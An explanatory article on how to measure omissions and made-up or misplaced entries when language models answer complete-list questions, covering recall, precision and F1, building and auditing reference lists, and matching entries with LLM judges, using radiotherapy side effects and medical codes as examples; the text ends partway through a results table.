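# Measuring what language models leave out and make up when asked for a complete list

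## Complete-list questions and the two ways to get them wrong

A complete-list question is one whose right answer is every item that meets a stated condition. Doctors, lawyers and researchers ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to list every drug a patient takes, every study on a subject or every country that has ratified a treaty. An answer can leave out items that belong on the list, and it can include items that don't. These two errors need separate measurements because an answer can have few of one kind and many of the other.

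Suppose a woman about to have radiotherapy for breast cancer asks two models for every known side effect. The consent form that the UK's Royal College of Radiologists (2023) publishes for this treatment lists early effects including breast swelling, a change in breast texture, sore throat, blistering skin and pneumonitis, an inflammation of the lungs that can cause cough and breathlessness. It lists late and long-term effects separately. One model answers with breast swelling, blistering skin and a sore throat. Each entry is right, but pneumonitis and all the late effects are missing. The other model gives everything on the form but adds cystitis (inflammation of the bladder) and blood in the urine. These are effects of radiotherapy to the pelvis, not the breast.

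Models make both errors in real tests. In *Can Language Models Identify Side Effects of Breast Cancer Radiation Treatments?*, Seah, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 21 patient profiles and asked for the side effects of each patient's radiotherapy. They compared the answers with a list that oncologists drew up from consent forms at two academic medical centers. The list had about 20 to 30 effects for most profiles. Several models wrongly listed cystitis and blood in the urine, and many missed pericarditis, a rare but serious inflammation of the sac around the heart.

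Leaving out a serious risk is still a mistake when the risk is rare. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, changed its consent guidance in November 2020. According to Medical Protection's *The new GMC guidance on consent*, doctors should usually tell patients about "any risk of serious harm, however unlikely it is to occur". A list of only the common effects doesn't meet that standard, even if it is accurate.

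### What counts as an error

A request for a list is a complete-list question only if every item is required. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) calls this a strict list and distinguishes it from a flexible list, which needs only a sufficient number of items. The core ingredients of a dish form a strict list. Someone who asks which dishes use a certain ingredient wants a flexible list of several good examples, and two answers with different dishes can be equally good. A tester has to decide which kind of list a question calls for before scoring, because a missing item is an error in a strict list but may not be one in a flexible list.

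The tester scores an answer against the reference list, which contains the valid items. An omission is a valid item that the model left out, and a false entry is an invalid item that it listed. A false entry can be fabricated or misplaced. A fabricated entry names something that does not exist, such as a study that nobody wrote. A misplaced entry names something real that does not meet the condition in the question, such as cystitis in the list for breast radiotherapy. The tester can catch a fabricated entry by searching a drug register or a library catalog, but a misplaced entry will pass that search, so someone has to compare it with the condition.

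Researchers often call false content "hallucination", but they define the word differently. Seah and colleagues apply it to the bladder effects above, which are real conditions in the wrong list. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual questions, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model guesses incorrectly when it does not know the answer. Comparing hallucination rates from two studies therefore requires checking both definitions.

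### Recall, precision and F1

The standard measures, recall and precision, come from information retrieval, the study of search systems. *Evaluation*, a chapter of C. J. van Rijsbergen's textbook on that subject, credits Cyril Cleverdon with an early statement of them in 1966, among six measurable qualities of a search system. Recall is the proportion of the relevant material that the system retrieves, and precision is the proportion of the retrieved material that is relevant. When a model is asked for a list, recall is the share of the reference list that the model listed, and precision is the share of the model's entries that are valid.

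Suppose a question has 10 valid items and a model lists 8 entries, of which 6 are valid. Each item then falls into one cell of a table.

| | Valid | Not valid |
|---|---|---|
| Listed by the model | 6 true positives | 2 false positives |
| Not listed | 4 false negatives | no count |

A true positive is a valid item that the model listed. A false positive is a false entry, and a false negative is an omission. The measures follow from these counts:

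- recall = true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives) = 6 ÷ 10 = 0.60
- precision = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives) = 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.90 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two values. With a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.10, the ordinary average is 0.50 and F1 is 0.18. F1 is useful for ranking models, but it does not show which of the two errors lowered the score.

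The fourth cell of the table is empty because nobody can count all the things that are not side effects of breast radiotherapy and that the model did not mention. In a fixed collection of documents, a tester can count the irrelevant ones that the system correctly left out, and van Rijsbergen's chapter includes a measure, fallout, that uses this count. Ordinary accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, also needs this count, so it has no clear meaning for a list that answers an open question.

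In the example, one measure can rise while the other stays the same or falls. If the model deletes its 2 false entries, precision rises from 0.75 to 1.00, but recall stays at 0.60 because 4 items are still missing. If it keeps them and adds 4 guesses, one of them valid, recall rises to 0.70 and precision falls to 7 ÷ 12, or 0.58. The reference list fixes the denominator of recall, but the denominator of precision is the number of entries the model writes. A model that writes only the item with the strongest support can therefore have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10.

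### Why tests with one right answer cannot show omissions

Many well-known tests of factual knowledge ask for a single fact. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) has 1,000 such questions, such as which university awarded a certain scientist a bachelor's degree. A grader model marks each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. The researchers removed non-numeric questions whose sources pointed to more than one distinct answer. That was sensible for their purpose, but it also removed any question on which a model could have given only part of the right answer.

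Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make the same point with formulas in *DeepSearchQA*. When the reference list has one item, F1 can only be 1 or 0, and an answer can be partly correct only when the right answer is a set. In a single-answer test, the closest thing to an omission is a refusal to answer, which the user can see, whereas a list that stops at item 6 of 10 looks finished. SimpleQA Verified also reports an "F1", defined as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Because it counts questions, it cannot be compared with an F1 that counts entries.

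Tests of longer answers have often had a similar flaw, because they check only what the model wrote. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) describes the usual procedure, in which software splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia to produce a precision score. A fact that the model left out produces no claim to check. One earlier method estimated recall by dividing the number of supported claims by a target, the median number of claims that a group of models had produced. Jafari and colleagues object that this target depends on how the models under test behave. If all of them write short answers, the target is low and every answer seems fairly complete. Avoiding this problem requires a list drawn up independently of the models.

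### Rarely wrong and still incomplete

A list can be mostly accurate and still leave out most of the known answers. When models were asked to list side effects freely in the study by Seah and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B had a precision of 0.81 and GPT-5.3 had 0.79, a difference well within the margin of error, but their recall was 0.25 and 0.60. A hospital that checked only whether the entries were true would have rated the two models as equals, though Gemma gave a quarter of the known effects and GPT-5.3 gave three fifths. LLaMA-3.1-8B had a higher recall than Gemma, 0.47, but its precision was 0.15, which means between five and six false entries for each valid one. Gemma-2-9B and LLaMA-3.1-8B are small models from 2024, so their scores are no guide to current systems, but they show how widely rates of omission and fabrication can differ on the same task.

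Newer and larger models can also be accurate but incomplete. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 508 questions about hospital patients. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best average recall, 0.78, so its answers left out, on average, more than a fifth of the facts in the reference answers. In a sample of 50 questions drawn from across the models, 99.2% of the facts in the responses agreed with the patient's record.

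Precision in the same study was still low, at 0.43 for Claude Opus 4.7 in its basic setup. The models had added true details about the patient that were not in the reference answers. Some such details go beyond what the question asked. Others may be unlisted valid items, which are correct entries that the scoring counts as false because the reference list lacks them. A tester who finds low precision should read a sample of the entries scored as false before concluding that the model made things up.

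Omissions commonly outnumber false entries in lists taken from documents, though the LLaMA result shows that this pattern does not hold everywhere. *Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026) studied medication lists taken from the records of 200 patients, using 20 combinations of model and data format. Average precision was at least as high as average recall in every combination.

### How a language model writes a list

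A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each one based on the question and everything it has written so far. After each entry in a list, it either starts another or ends the answer. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) looked inside two small models as they listed three cities, songs or films. At each step, the models first raised the scores of all the candidate answers, then lowered the scores of those they had already given. The study covered only lists that the models got entirely right, so it explains more about how models avoid repeating answers than about why they leave answers out.

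Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, express the probability of a list as the product of the probabilities of each entry, given the question and the entries before it, and the probability of stopping after the last one. The formula doesn't compare the finished list with the full set of valid items. A model can stop early for several reasons, but in each case a reader can't see what is missing from the list, as they could see a false entry and challenge it. To test this difference, the researchers planted errors in answer keys and asked models to review them. After they subtracted false alarms on faultless keys, the detection rate was 0.30 for extra items and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

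Their account covers models that answer in one pass. Many current models reason at length before they answer and can add or remove entries as they do, but they still have to decide when the list is complete.

### Three settings

The same question can test quite different abilities, depending on where the model gets its items.

In the closed-book setting, the model answers from what it learned in training, without search or supplied documents. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tests models this way with 9,045 questions whose answers have 3 to 10 elements. The paper gives the example of a clinician asking which drugs were approved for a condition in a specific period. Every model's score rose sharply when it was given the Wikipedia page that held the answer, so a poor closed-book score does not show that a model is bad at making lists from a text.

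In extraction, the valid items are all in a document that the user supplies, such as a patient's record. An item missing from the record therefore belongs in neither the reference list nor the answer, however plausible it is. Some records are too long for a model to read at once. In the study by Cahoon and colleagues, the typical patient had about 400 notes, and some setups first searched the record for relevant passages. This still counts as extraction, because the record alone determines which items are valid.

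In compilation by search, the model has to find the items itself, on the web or in a database of publications, and often no single page has them all. According to Gupta and colleagues, the model must collect items from scattered sources, recognize when two names refer to the same item, and decide when to stop looking. Deciding when to stop is hard because when a search finds nothing more, the list may be complete, or the remaining items may be somewhere the model has not looked.

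## Making the reference list and wording the question

An error in the reference list becomes an error in the recall or precision score. To make the list, the tester decides what counts as an item, takes the items from a source, asks a second person to check them, and audits a sample to estimate how many errors remain. The question then has to ask for exactly what the list contains.

### Deciding what counts as an item

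The tester first writes down the condition an item must meet. "Side effects of breast radiotherapy" is too loose, because the effects depend on whether the treatment covers the breast alone or the lymph nodes as well. Seah and colleagues therefore linked each of five kinds of treatment to its own side effects. Loose conditions are common even in careful projects. For ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had people write roughly 10,000 questions from Wikipedia tables. Other people checked the questions and marked 2,502 as vague and 532 as having missing items.

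The condition should also cover everything the user needs. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a paper on benchmark design, calls this content validity and defines it as whether a task represents all important aspects of what it measures. A reference list of only the common side effects would lack content validity.

The next choice is the level of detail. In *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage*, Le Bronnec and Yokota (2026) note that a test must define which outputs are valid and when two valid outputs count as the same result. Redness, peeling and blistering could be three items or one item, "skin reactions", and the choice changes the denominator of recall. For diagnoses, Le Bronnec and Yokota matched every reference item to a code in the UMLS, a large catalog of medical concepts, so that two names for one disease count once.

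The list also needs a cut-off date. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's guidelines replace "What are the Flying Star Cafe locations?" with a question about the locations that opened from 2000 to 2024, and all their answers hold as of December 31, 2024. Long lists go out of date faster than single facts because one change makes the whole list wrong. If each item has an independent 2% chance of changing within a year, a list of 30 items has a 45% chance of at least one change. In a closed-book test, the date should also fall before the models' training data ends. Otherwise, events that a model could not have learned about count as omissions.

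### Choosing a source

When an official body decides what belongs on a list, its own list is the safest source. For example, the International Astronomical Union recognizes 88 constellations, so its list is complete. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeBerg*, compiled 1,183 lists of 5 to 161 items from official websites, government documents, textbooks and ontologies (structured catalogs of the things in a field). They used Wikipedia only where a list was stable and well cited. They also left out disputed topics, which makes the lists more reliable but limits the test to settled knowledge.

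A registry causes errors when its scope differs from the question's. A national drug register may list every drug approved in that country, but it is incomplete for a question about drugs in use worldwide. Ontologies of open-ended subjects also have gaps. WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, lacks some real synonyms. In their study of model-written answer keys, Chen and colleagues therefore treat precision measured against it as a lower bound.

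No official body decides the full list of side effects of a treatment, so testers rely on experts to make one. A team that included more than seven breast radiation oncologists made the radiotherapy list. Experts can judge whether the evidence for an effect is strong enough to include it, but another panel might set a different threshold. Seah and colleagues note that researchers often identify new side effects and that some are debated.

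Experts need to draw up the reference list specifically for the test, because the records of their everyday work are often much shorter. *EarlyDx* (2026) uses the diagnoses in the billing codes for emergency visits, about 1.4 per visit. An experienced clinician working from the same patient records listed 2.58 per visit and had a precision of only 0.20. The billing codes leave out diagnoses that doctors considered at admission and later ruled out, so the scoring counts these as false even if they were reasonable at the time. *EarlyDx* therefore attributes the difference in list length to the test and does not conclude that the longer lists were clinically unjustified.

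Tables have clear boundaries, since every row either meets the condition or doesn't, but a table can itself be incomplete. ListQA's checkers looked for missing items only in the table behind each question, so a model that names a valid item that the table lacks scores lower on precision. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran reduce this risk with narrow conditions, and they publish the address of each source page so that others can correct the list.

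If a program computes the reference list from a rule, no item can be missing. Chen and colleagues showed models 15 words and asked, for example, for those with a double letter. Such a test measures how well a model applies a rule and lists the results, but it reveals little about what the model knows.

When the rule runs on real-world data, errors in the data can end up in the list. QUEST, a set of questions about films, books and other subjects, builds its lists by combining Wikipedia categories, and human raters then checked them. Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, rechecked 100 of the questions and still found errors. For "Swiss Films about stalking", they decided that *One Way Trip 3D*, which was on the original list, did not match.

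### Lists written by models

Language models can write reference lists with little human effort. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 propose diagnoses for patients' questions and kept those that at least two models agreed on. Two clinicians then checked the lists for 50 questions. Both clinicians added at least one diagnosis to the list of plausible ones for 18% of questions, and to the list of dangerous ones that a doctor must not miss for 20%. Both removed at least one entry from these lists for only 6% and 2% of questions, respectively. The pattern was reversed for the short list of the most likely diagnoses, where both added at least one entry for 4% of questions and removed at least one for 8%. We would expect this if models mostly leave out the less obvious items.

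The clinicians agreed more on whether something was missing than on what it was. They never added the same diagnosis to a list of plausible diagnoses. Missing items are hard for people to find too, and one reviewer's additions will not make a list complete.

A reference list written by a model tends to have the same gaps as the models it is used to test. Models learn from much of the same text, so many of them will omit items that rarely appear in it. A majority vote can make the problem worse, because it removes correct items that only one model listed. If each of three models independently lists an item with probability 0.9, at least two of them list it with probability 0.97. If each lists it with probability 0.3, as might be the case for an obscure item, at least two list it with probability 0.22.

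These gaps in the reference list also distort the scores. If a model names a missing item, the item is counted as made up, and a model that leaves it out loses no recall. Asking another model to review the list probably won't fix this, because models notice extra items in an answer key much more often than missing ones.

It is better to use models to suggest candidates. The tester combines the lists from several models, including items that only one model named, and a person accepts or rejects each item. In the example above, the obscure item would reach the reviewer with probability 0.66 instead of 0.22. The reviewer has more false entries to remove, but can at least see them.

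### Checking the list and reporting its error rate

The second person should check the whole list against the source for missing items as well as wrong ones. ListQA's checkers approved 39% of the draft questions as they were. Another 51% needed small corrections, mostly to typing and phrasing, and the team discarded 10%. At least one more reviewer then verified each correction.

After the corrections, the tester audits a random sample and reports the error rate with a confidence interval. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran audited 481 questions and found errors in 8, or 1.7%, with a 95% interval from 0.8% to 3.2%. Ambiguous wording caused most of the errors.

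This figure does not show how complete the lists are, because the auditors used the same tables as the writers and could not find items missing from them. Checking for such items requires a second source, such as another registry or an expert who has not seen the list. The sample also has to be large enough to give the precision needed. In the audit by Li and colleagues, the 20% figure comes from 10 of 50 questions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 33%.

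### What an incomplete list does to the scores

Suppose 50 items meet the condition but the reference list has only 40 of them. Model A names 45 items, all valid, of which 36 are on the list and 9 are not. Its measured recall is 36 ÷ 40 = 0.90, which matches its true recall, 45 ÷ 50. Its measured precision is 36 ÷ 45 = 0.80, but its true precision is 1.00 because every item it named is valid.

Recall is correct here only because the model named the same share of the unlisted items (9 of 10) as of the listed ones (36 of 40). We could expect similar shares if the items missing from the list were a random selection, but they are often the obscure ones, which the model is also more likely to omit. Model B, for example, named the same 36 listed items but only 2 of the 10 unlisted ones.

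| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid items named | 45 | 38 |
| Of these, on the list | 36 | 36 |
| Measured recall | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| True recall | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Measured precision | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| True precision | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Measured F1 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| True F1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

True recall is a weighted average of recall on the listed and the unlisted valid items. For model B it is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.76, so the measured value of 0.90 is 0.14 too high. Model A has higher true recall than model B but a lower measured F1, because each valid item it names that is missing from the list lowers its measured precision. Invalid items on the list cause a different error, lowering the measured recall of a model that correctly leaves them out.

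Reference lists omit valid items often enough to matter. *Answering Open-Domain Multi-Answer Questions via a Recall-then-Verify Framework* (2021) examined a small sample of 25 entries that the scoring had counted as wrong. Seven were valid answers missing from the reference list, 13 were listed answers in different words, and only 5 were wrong.

Scales and colleagues corrected their lists by pooling the answers on the original list with those from every system they tested, then sorting them by hand into matches, non-matches and debatable cases. Debatable answers don't affect the score, whether or not the model lists them, so a disputed topic can stay in the test instead of being excluded. Based on the rise in scores after the revision, they estimate that a third or more of the apparent errors in earlier experiments came from wrong or debatable reference answers. However, they had also changed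 how they presented the documents to the model, which may explain part of the rise.

Pooling corrects measured precision better than measured recall. The reference list still lacks any valid item that was missing from the original list and that no system named, so measured recall can remain too high. When the tester adds a new model, someone has to review its unlisted entries, or the scoring will count the valid ones as false.

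### Wording the question

The question should state the same condition, level of detail and date as the reference list, and ask for every item. A suitable wording would be: "List every drug that the US Food and Drug Administration approved for ovarian cancer from January 1, 2020 to December 31, 2024. Give generic names, one per line. If there were none, write 'none'."

If the question doesn't include the word "every", a model may reasonably list only the most important items. Seah and colleagues describe their open prompt as a request for the "relevant" side effects, so some of the omissions they found may reflect that wording. Even requests with the same meaning can give different results. When Chen and colleagues tried four wordings on one model, F1 ranged from 0.46 to 0.57. A tester should therefore give every model the same wording and, if possible, repeat the test with a second wording.

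The question should allow an empty answer because some conditions have no valid items. After the review by Scales and colleagues, 12 of the 100 questions had no clear match left. One asked for NBC films about ideologies set in outer space. A model that always lists something will give false entries for these questions. Recall is undefined when the reference list is empty, so the tester has to decide in advance how to score them. ListQA has no such questions because each of its answers has at least three elements.

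It is usually better not to state the expected number of items. Most users don't know the number, and giving it helps a model decide when to stop, which is part of what the test should measure. It can also encourage a model to fill the list with guesses. When Seah and colleagues asked for 20 to 30 side effects, about the true number for most patients, precision fell by 0.09 to 0.52 in all seven models, while recall changed little in most. A minimum higher than the number of valid items also limits precision, which cannot exceed 0.50 if a question requires 20 items and only 10 are valid.

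### Limits on the length of the answer

A cap on the number of entries limits recall. If an answer may have at most *k* entries and the reference list has *n* items, the highest possible recall is *k* ÷ *n*, or 1 if *k* is at least *n*. The diagnosis task of Le Bronnec and Yokota allows seven entries per attempt. For a case with 19 valid diagnoses, a single attempt has a maximum recall of 7 ÷ 19 = 0.37. A model that names six valid diagnoses and one invalid one has a recall of 0.32, which looks poor but is 86% of the maximum. The task's main score combines five attempts, which raises the limit to 35 different entries.

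If a model may name only seven items, its highest possible recall depends on the length of the reference list. For lists of 5, 10 and 19 items, the highest possible recall is 1.00, 0.70 and 0.37, so a perfect model would average 0.69. The tester should remove the cap or report this average beside the measured recall. A cap on the reference list can lower precision instead. Li and colleagues limited their lists of plausible diagnoses to 10, so a model that names 12 plausible diagnoses can have a precision of at most 0.83.

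A limit on answer length can have the same effect as a cap on entries. Seah and colleagues allowed 1,000 tokens, which is enough to list 30 side effects briefly, without explanations, but might cut off a list of 161 names. The tester should record whether each answer ended on its own or reached the limit, because the model may have gone on to list the missing items if it had had more room.

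## Matching the model's entries to the reference list

Models often name items differently from the reference list, such as "lung inflammation" for "pneumonitis" or "NE Patriots" for "New England Patriots". To score an answer, the tester splits it into entries, normalizes the names, and merges duplicates. The tester then pairs each entry with at most one reference item and judges whether the two names mean the same thing. A reference item without an accepted match counts as an omission, and an entry without one counts as false.

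### A missed synonym counts twice

Suppose the reference list has five side effects: fatigue, breast swelling, blistering skin, pneumonitis and pericarditis. A model names all five but writes "lung inflammation" for pneumonitis. If the scoring doesn't match the two terms, it counts pneumonitis as left out and "lung inflammation" as made up, although the model made neither error.

| | Synonym recognized | Synonym missed |
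|---|---|---|
| Matches | 5 | 4 |
| Omissions | 0 | 1 |
| False entries | 0 | 1 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |

A program that accepts only identical strings will often reject correct answers that are worded differently. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, cite an earlier test in which Mistral-7B, a small model, answered legal questions. Its F1 was 7.8% with exact matching and 60.1% with hand-written rules that accepted other valid wordings.

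In their own experiment, they used software that restricted a model to names from a fixed list, with one name for each thing. The F1 of Llama-3.1-70B rose from 32.3% to 46.0%. But the software also allowed only names that suited the kind of question, such as materials for a question about what an arch is made of, which ruled out many wrong answers. When it allowed the same 3.6 million names for every question, F1 was 35.8%. Exact matching therefore understated the model's performance, but probably by less than the 13.7-point rise suggests.

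Accepting similar-looking strings is not a safe solution. For a question about who owns a Paris Metro station, the reference answer was "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)". El Hamdani and colleagues point out that the wrong answer "Paris" is closer to this string than the right answer "RATP Group".

### Splitting, normalizing and merging

Zhang and colleagues split answers at commas, semicolons and line breaks, and remove bullets and numbers. Splitting at commas turns "Washington, D.C." into two entries, so it is safer to ask for one entry per line and split only at line breaks. An entry such as "nausea and vomiting" still needs splitting if the reference list has them as separate entries.

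A strict parser also measures whether the model followed the format. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran ignore anything outside the numbered list. In one of their examples, a model listed three basketball teams and then gave their tournament results in a sentence below the list, so all three results counted as incorrect. A tester who wants to measure knowledge should count such cases separately.

Normalizing starts with making capital letters, spaces and punctuation consistent. For medical names, the tester can then look up each one in a catalog that groups synonyms, such as MedDRA, which regulators use for side effects. *CTG-DB* (2026) did this with names from ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry of trials, and merged misspellings and variants such as "Nausea G1" into one term. Exact lookup found a MedDRA term for 10.5% of the distinct names of patients' conditions. Approximate matching found one for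 another 43.8%, which left almost half without a term.

Approximate matching can also change the meaning of an entry. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (2026) warns that the closest available MedDRA term is not always equivalent to the original term. The tester should therefore keep the model's wording beside the normalized name so a reviewer can see what changed.

Merging duplicates matters when a model lists one item under two names, such as a drug's brand and generic names. *M³-VQA* (2026), a test with questions about images, groups each answer's aliases and allows one match per group. A second alias still counts as an entry, so it lowers the score. If a model names nine valid drugs and repeats one under its brand name, precision is 9 ÷ 10 without merging and 9 ÷ 9 with it. A repeated item isn't false, so it is better to merge the two names and report the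 number of repeats.

### Finding the best pairs

In one-to-one assignment, each entry can match at most one reference item, and each item at most one entry. A program scores the similarity of every pair and then finds the set of pairs with the highest total score. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran score similarity with ROUGE-1, which measures shared words. For names without repeated words, the score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both names.

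Suppose a patient takes four drugs and a model lists three entries in the order shown. The table gives the ROUGE-1 score of each pair, with the best set of pairs in bold.

| Model's entry | insulin glargine | regular human insulin | metformin | aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insulin | 0.67 | **0.50** | 0 | 0 |
| insulin glargine | **1.00** | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| metformin | 0 | 0 | **1.00** | 0 |

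The bold pairs add up to 2.50. A simpler program might take the entries in order and give each one the best item still available. It would pair "insulin" with insulin glargine, which leaves regular human insulin for the entry "insulin glargine". The total would then be 2.07.

The pairing affects the final score. If the judge rejects "insulin" as too vague, the best pairing gives two correct entries, a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.50. The simpler program gives only one, metformin, so precision falls to 0.33 and recall to 0.25. Such conflicts may be uncommon. *Consensus Measures for Unstructured Biomedical Text Annotations* (Wullschleger, Kreis and colleagues, 2026) briefly compared the two methods on sets of medical terms and found no noticeable difference. But the best pairing takes little computing time for lists of ordinary length, so there is little reason to use the simpler method.

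Assignment also reduces the number of calls to the model judge, the language model that decides whether two names match. Checking every pair in the example would take 12 calls, but checking only the assigned pairs takes 3. With 30 entries and 30 reference items, the number of calls drops from 900 to 30. Accepting identical names without a call leaves only one pair to judge in the example. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that using a judge only where exact matching failed gave similar scores to using it for every answer.

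Matching by shared words can miss synonyms such as "dyspnea" and "shortness of breath", which have no words in common. In a worked example by Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, an entry shared no word with the remaining reference item, so the scoring left it unpaired and marked it incorrect without sending it to the judge. This problem rarely affects their lists of names, dates and titles. For side effects, the tester should add known synonyms to each reference item or score the pairs by meaning.

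The usual way to score how similar two terms are in meaning is to compare their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text. This method can match terms that are related but not equivalent. When Wullschleger and colleagues tested embeddings on ICD-11, the World Health Organization's catalog of diseases, errors rose considerably when the wrong pairs were sibling terms, broader terms or names with similar spelling. Embeddings can still suggest pairs, as long as a judge then checks each one.

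### Judging the pairs

A judge needs written rules. Zhang and colleagues tell theirs to accept aliases, abbreviations, translations and small spelling differences, and to reject related items and different things with similar names. They also tell it to answer "false" when it is unsure, so doubtful cases lower both recall and precision.

Their judge compares each entry with the whole reference list and returns only "true" or "false". It does not record which item matched, so if a model gives two names for one item, the program could count them as two items. Asking the judge for the number of the matching item would prevent this.

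Judging one pair at a time also avoids errors that judges make with whole lists. In *ReCoQA* (2026), a test of questions about real estate, judges marked correct lists as wrong when the items were in reverse order. Overall scores from judging and exact matching differed by at most 0.0031, and the researchers chose exact matching, which can be the better method when the right answers are fixed strings from a database.

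### Checking the judge against people

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked their scorer on 571 answers by GPT-5.4, Qwen 3.5 122B-A10B and Claude Opus 4.7. People graded all 3,313 entries by the same rules as the judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The F1 scores from the human grades and from the scorer correlated at 0.965. The program also paired entries correctly in 99.7% of cases.

The scorer gave all three models slightly lower F1 scores than people did, a consistent difference that a high correlation can hide. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, got 0.346 from the scorer and 0.374 from people. For entries with several fields, average F1 was 0.160 with the judge and 0.185 with people.

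On single entries, the judge and people agreed 92.8% of the time. When most entries deserve the same grade, two graders would often agree by chance, so raw agreement overstates how well they match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Here it was 0.793, which implies that the judge and people would have agreed on about 65% of entries by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) recommends treating kappa as the main figure. In its three sets of tests, kappa was on average 10 to 39 points lower than raw agreement.

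The choice of judge had a small effect on the scores. Four judges, the smallest with 4 billion parameters, scored the same 9,045 answers by Claude Opus 4.6, and the average F1 ranged from 0.345 to 0.362. Repeating the scoring five times with one judge changed a model's average by at most 0.0017. The difference between judges is still about as large as the gap between some leading models, so a tester should use the same judge for every model.

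The judge should also come from a different family than the models under test, if possible. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) cites evidence that judges favor their own answers and those of closely related models, as well as longer and better-formatted answers. A check like Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's is worth repeating for a new subject, because their entries were mostly names and titles, not medical terms with many synonyms.

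### Broader terms, partial matches and several fields

"Insulin" is broader than "regular human insulin", and "Tuckahoe marble" is narrower than "marble". Whether such pairs match depends on what the user needs. A patient who reads "heart problems" has not learned about pericarditis, but "marble" may be a good enough answer about an arch. The tester can grade these pairs as "broader" or "narrower" and report two scores, one that counts them as matches and one that doesn't.

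Broad entries cause another problem in one-to-one assignment. If the reference list has redness, peeling and blistering, the entry "skin reactions" can match only one of them, even under a lenient rule. The other two then count as omissions.

Numbers and dates need a tolerance. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran instruct their judge to accept 115,000 and 124,000 for a reference value of "120k" but reject 113,000. The scorer in *Ko-WideSearch* (2026), a test of Korean web searches, accepts numbers within 5% and treats a year as a match for a full date in that year. It handles dates separately from other numbers, which is necessary because a 5% tolerance would accept any year within 101 years of 2020.

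Some entries have several fields, such as a drug, its dose and how often the patient takes it. The usual method is to choose a key that identifies each entry, pair entries by that key, and compare the other fields. If a patient takes the same drug at two doses, the drug name alone is not enough to tell the entries apart. *WideSearch* (2025), another search test, allows keys made of several columns. When no single field is a reliable key, the program can score each pair by the share of fields that agree, as in *STAR-OPD* (2026), which extracts opinions from reviews.

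Suppose the record lists metformin, 500 mg, twice a day, and the model writes 850 mg. If only drug names are scored, this entry is correct. If whole entries are scored, it counts as both an omission and a false entry, just as if the model had left out metformin and invented another drug. *Ko-WideSearch* therefore reports separate scores for keys, single fields and complete rows. For list-valued fields, *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) gives partial credit and applies a penalty factor of 0.8 to incomplete or excess content. Partial credit is useful for comparing models, but a single averaged score can hide a wrong dose.

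### Separating fabricated from misplaced entries

After matching, the tester looks up each false entry in an authoritative register to find the fabricated ones, then checks whether the rest meet the condition in the question. Those that do are unlisted valid items, and the others are misplaced entries.

In one example from Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, a model listed "Wonderlus" among the winners of a South African film award. The film exists and was nominated in 2017 but did not win, so the entry is misplaced.

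For entries such as citations, the tester should check that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same record, rather than look up a single field. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) found invented titles attached to real journals, recombined surnames of real researchers, and close paraphrases of real titles. Each field looked plausible, but no publication had all of them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a hand-coded sample of 100 fabricated citations, of which 66 were wholly invented and 27 had partly corrupted details. The tester should count these two kinds separately.

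### Medical codes that do not exist

This kind of lookup is simple in SNOMED CT, a standard catalog of clinical terms, because every concept has a numeric code. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to assign codes to terms in hospital discharge summaries. The test set had 68 summaries and about 24,000 coded terms. The paper defines a hallucination as a code that does not exist in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT.

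They tested each model in four conditions:

- **Marked terms:** the model received the location of each term and had to supply only the code.
- **End to end:** the model had to find the terms, give their exact character positions and supply the codes.
- **Quoted terms:** the model quoted each term and said which occurrence it meant, instead of counting characters.
- **Retrieval:** the model quoted the terms, a program searched the catalog for the five closest concepts, and the model chose among them.

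The table gives the share of all codes that did not exist, then the same share with each distinct code counted once.

| Condition | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
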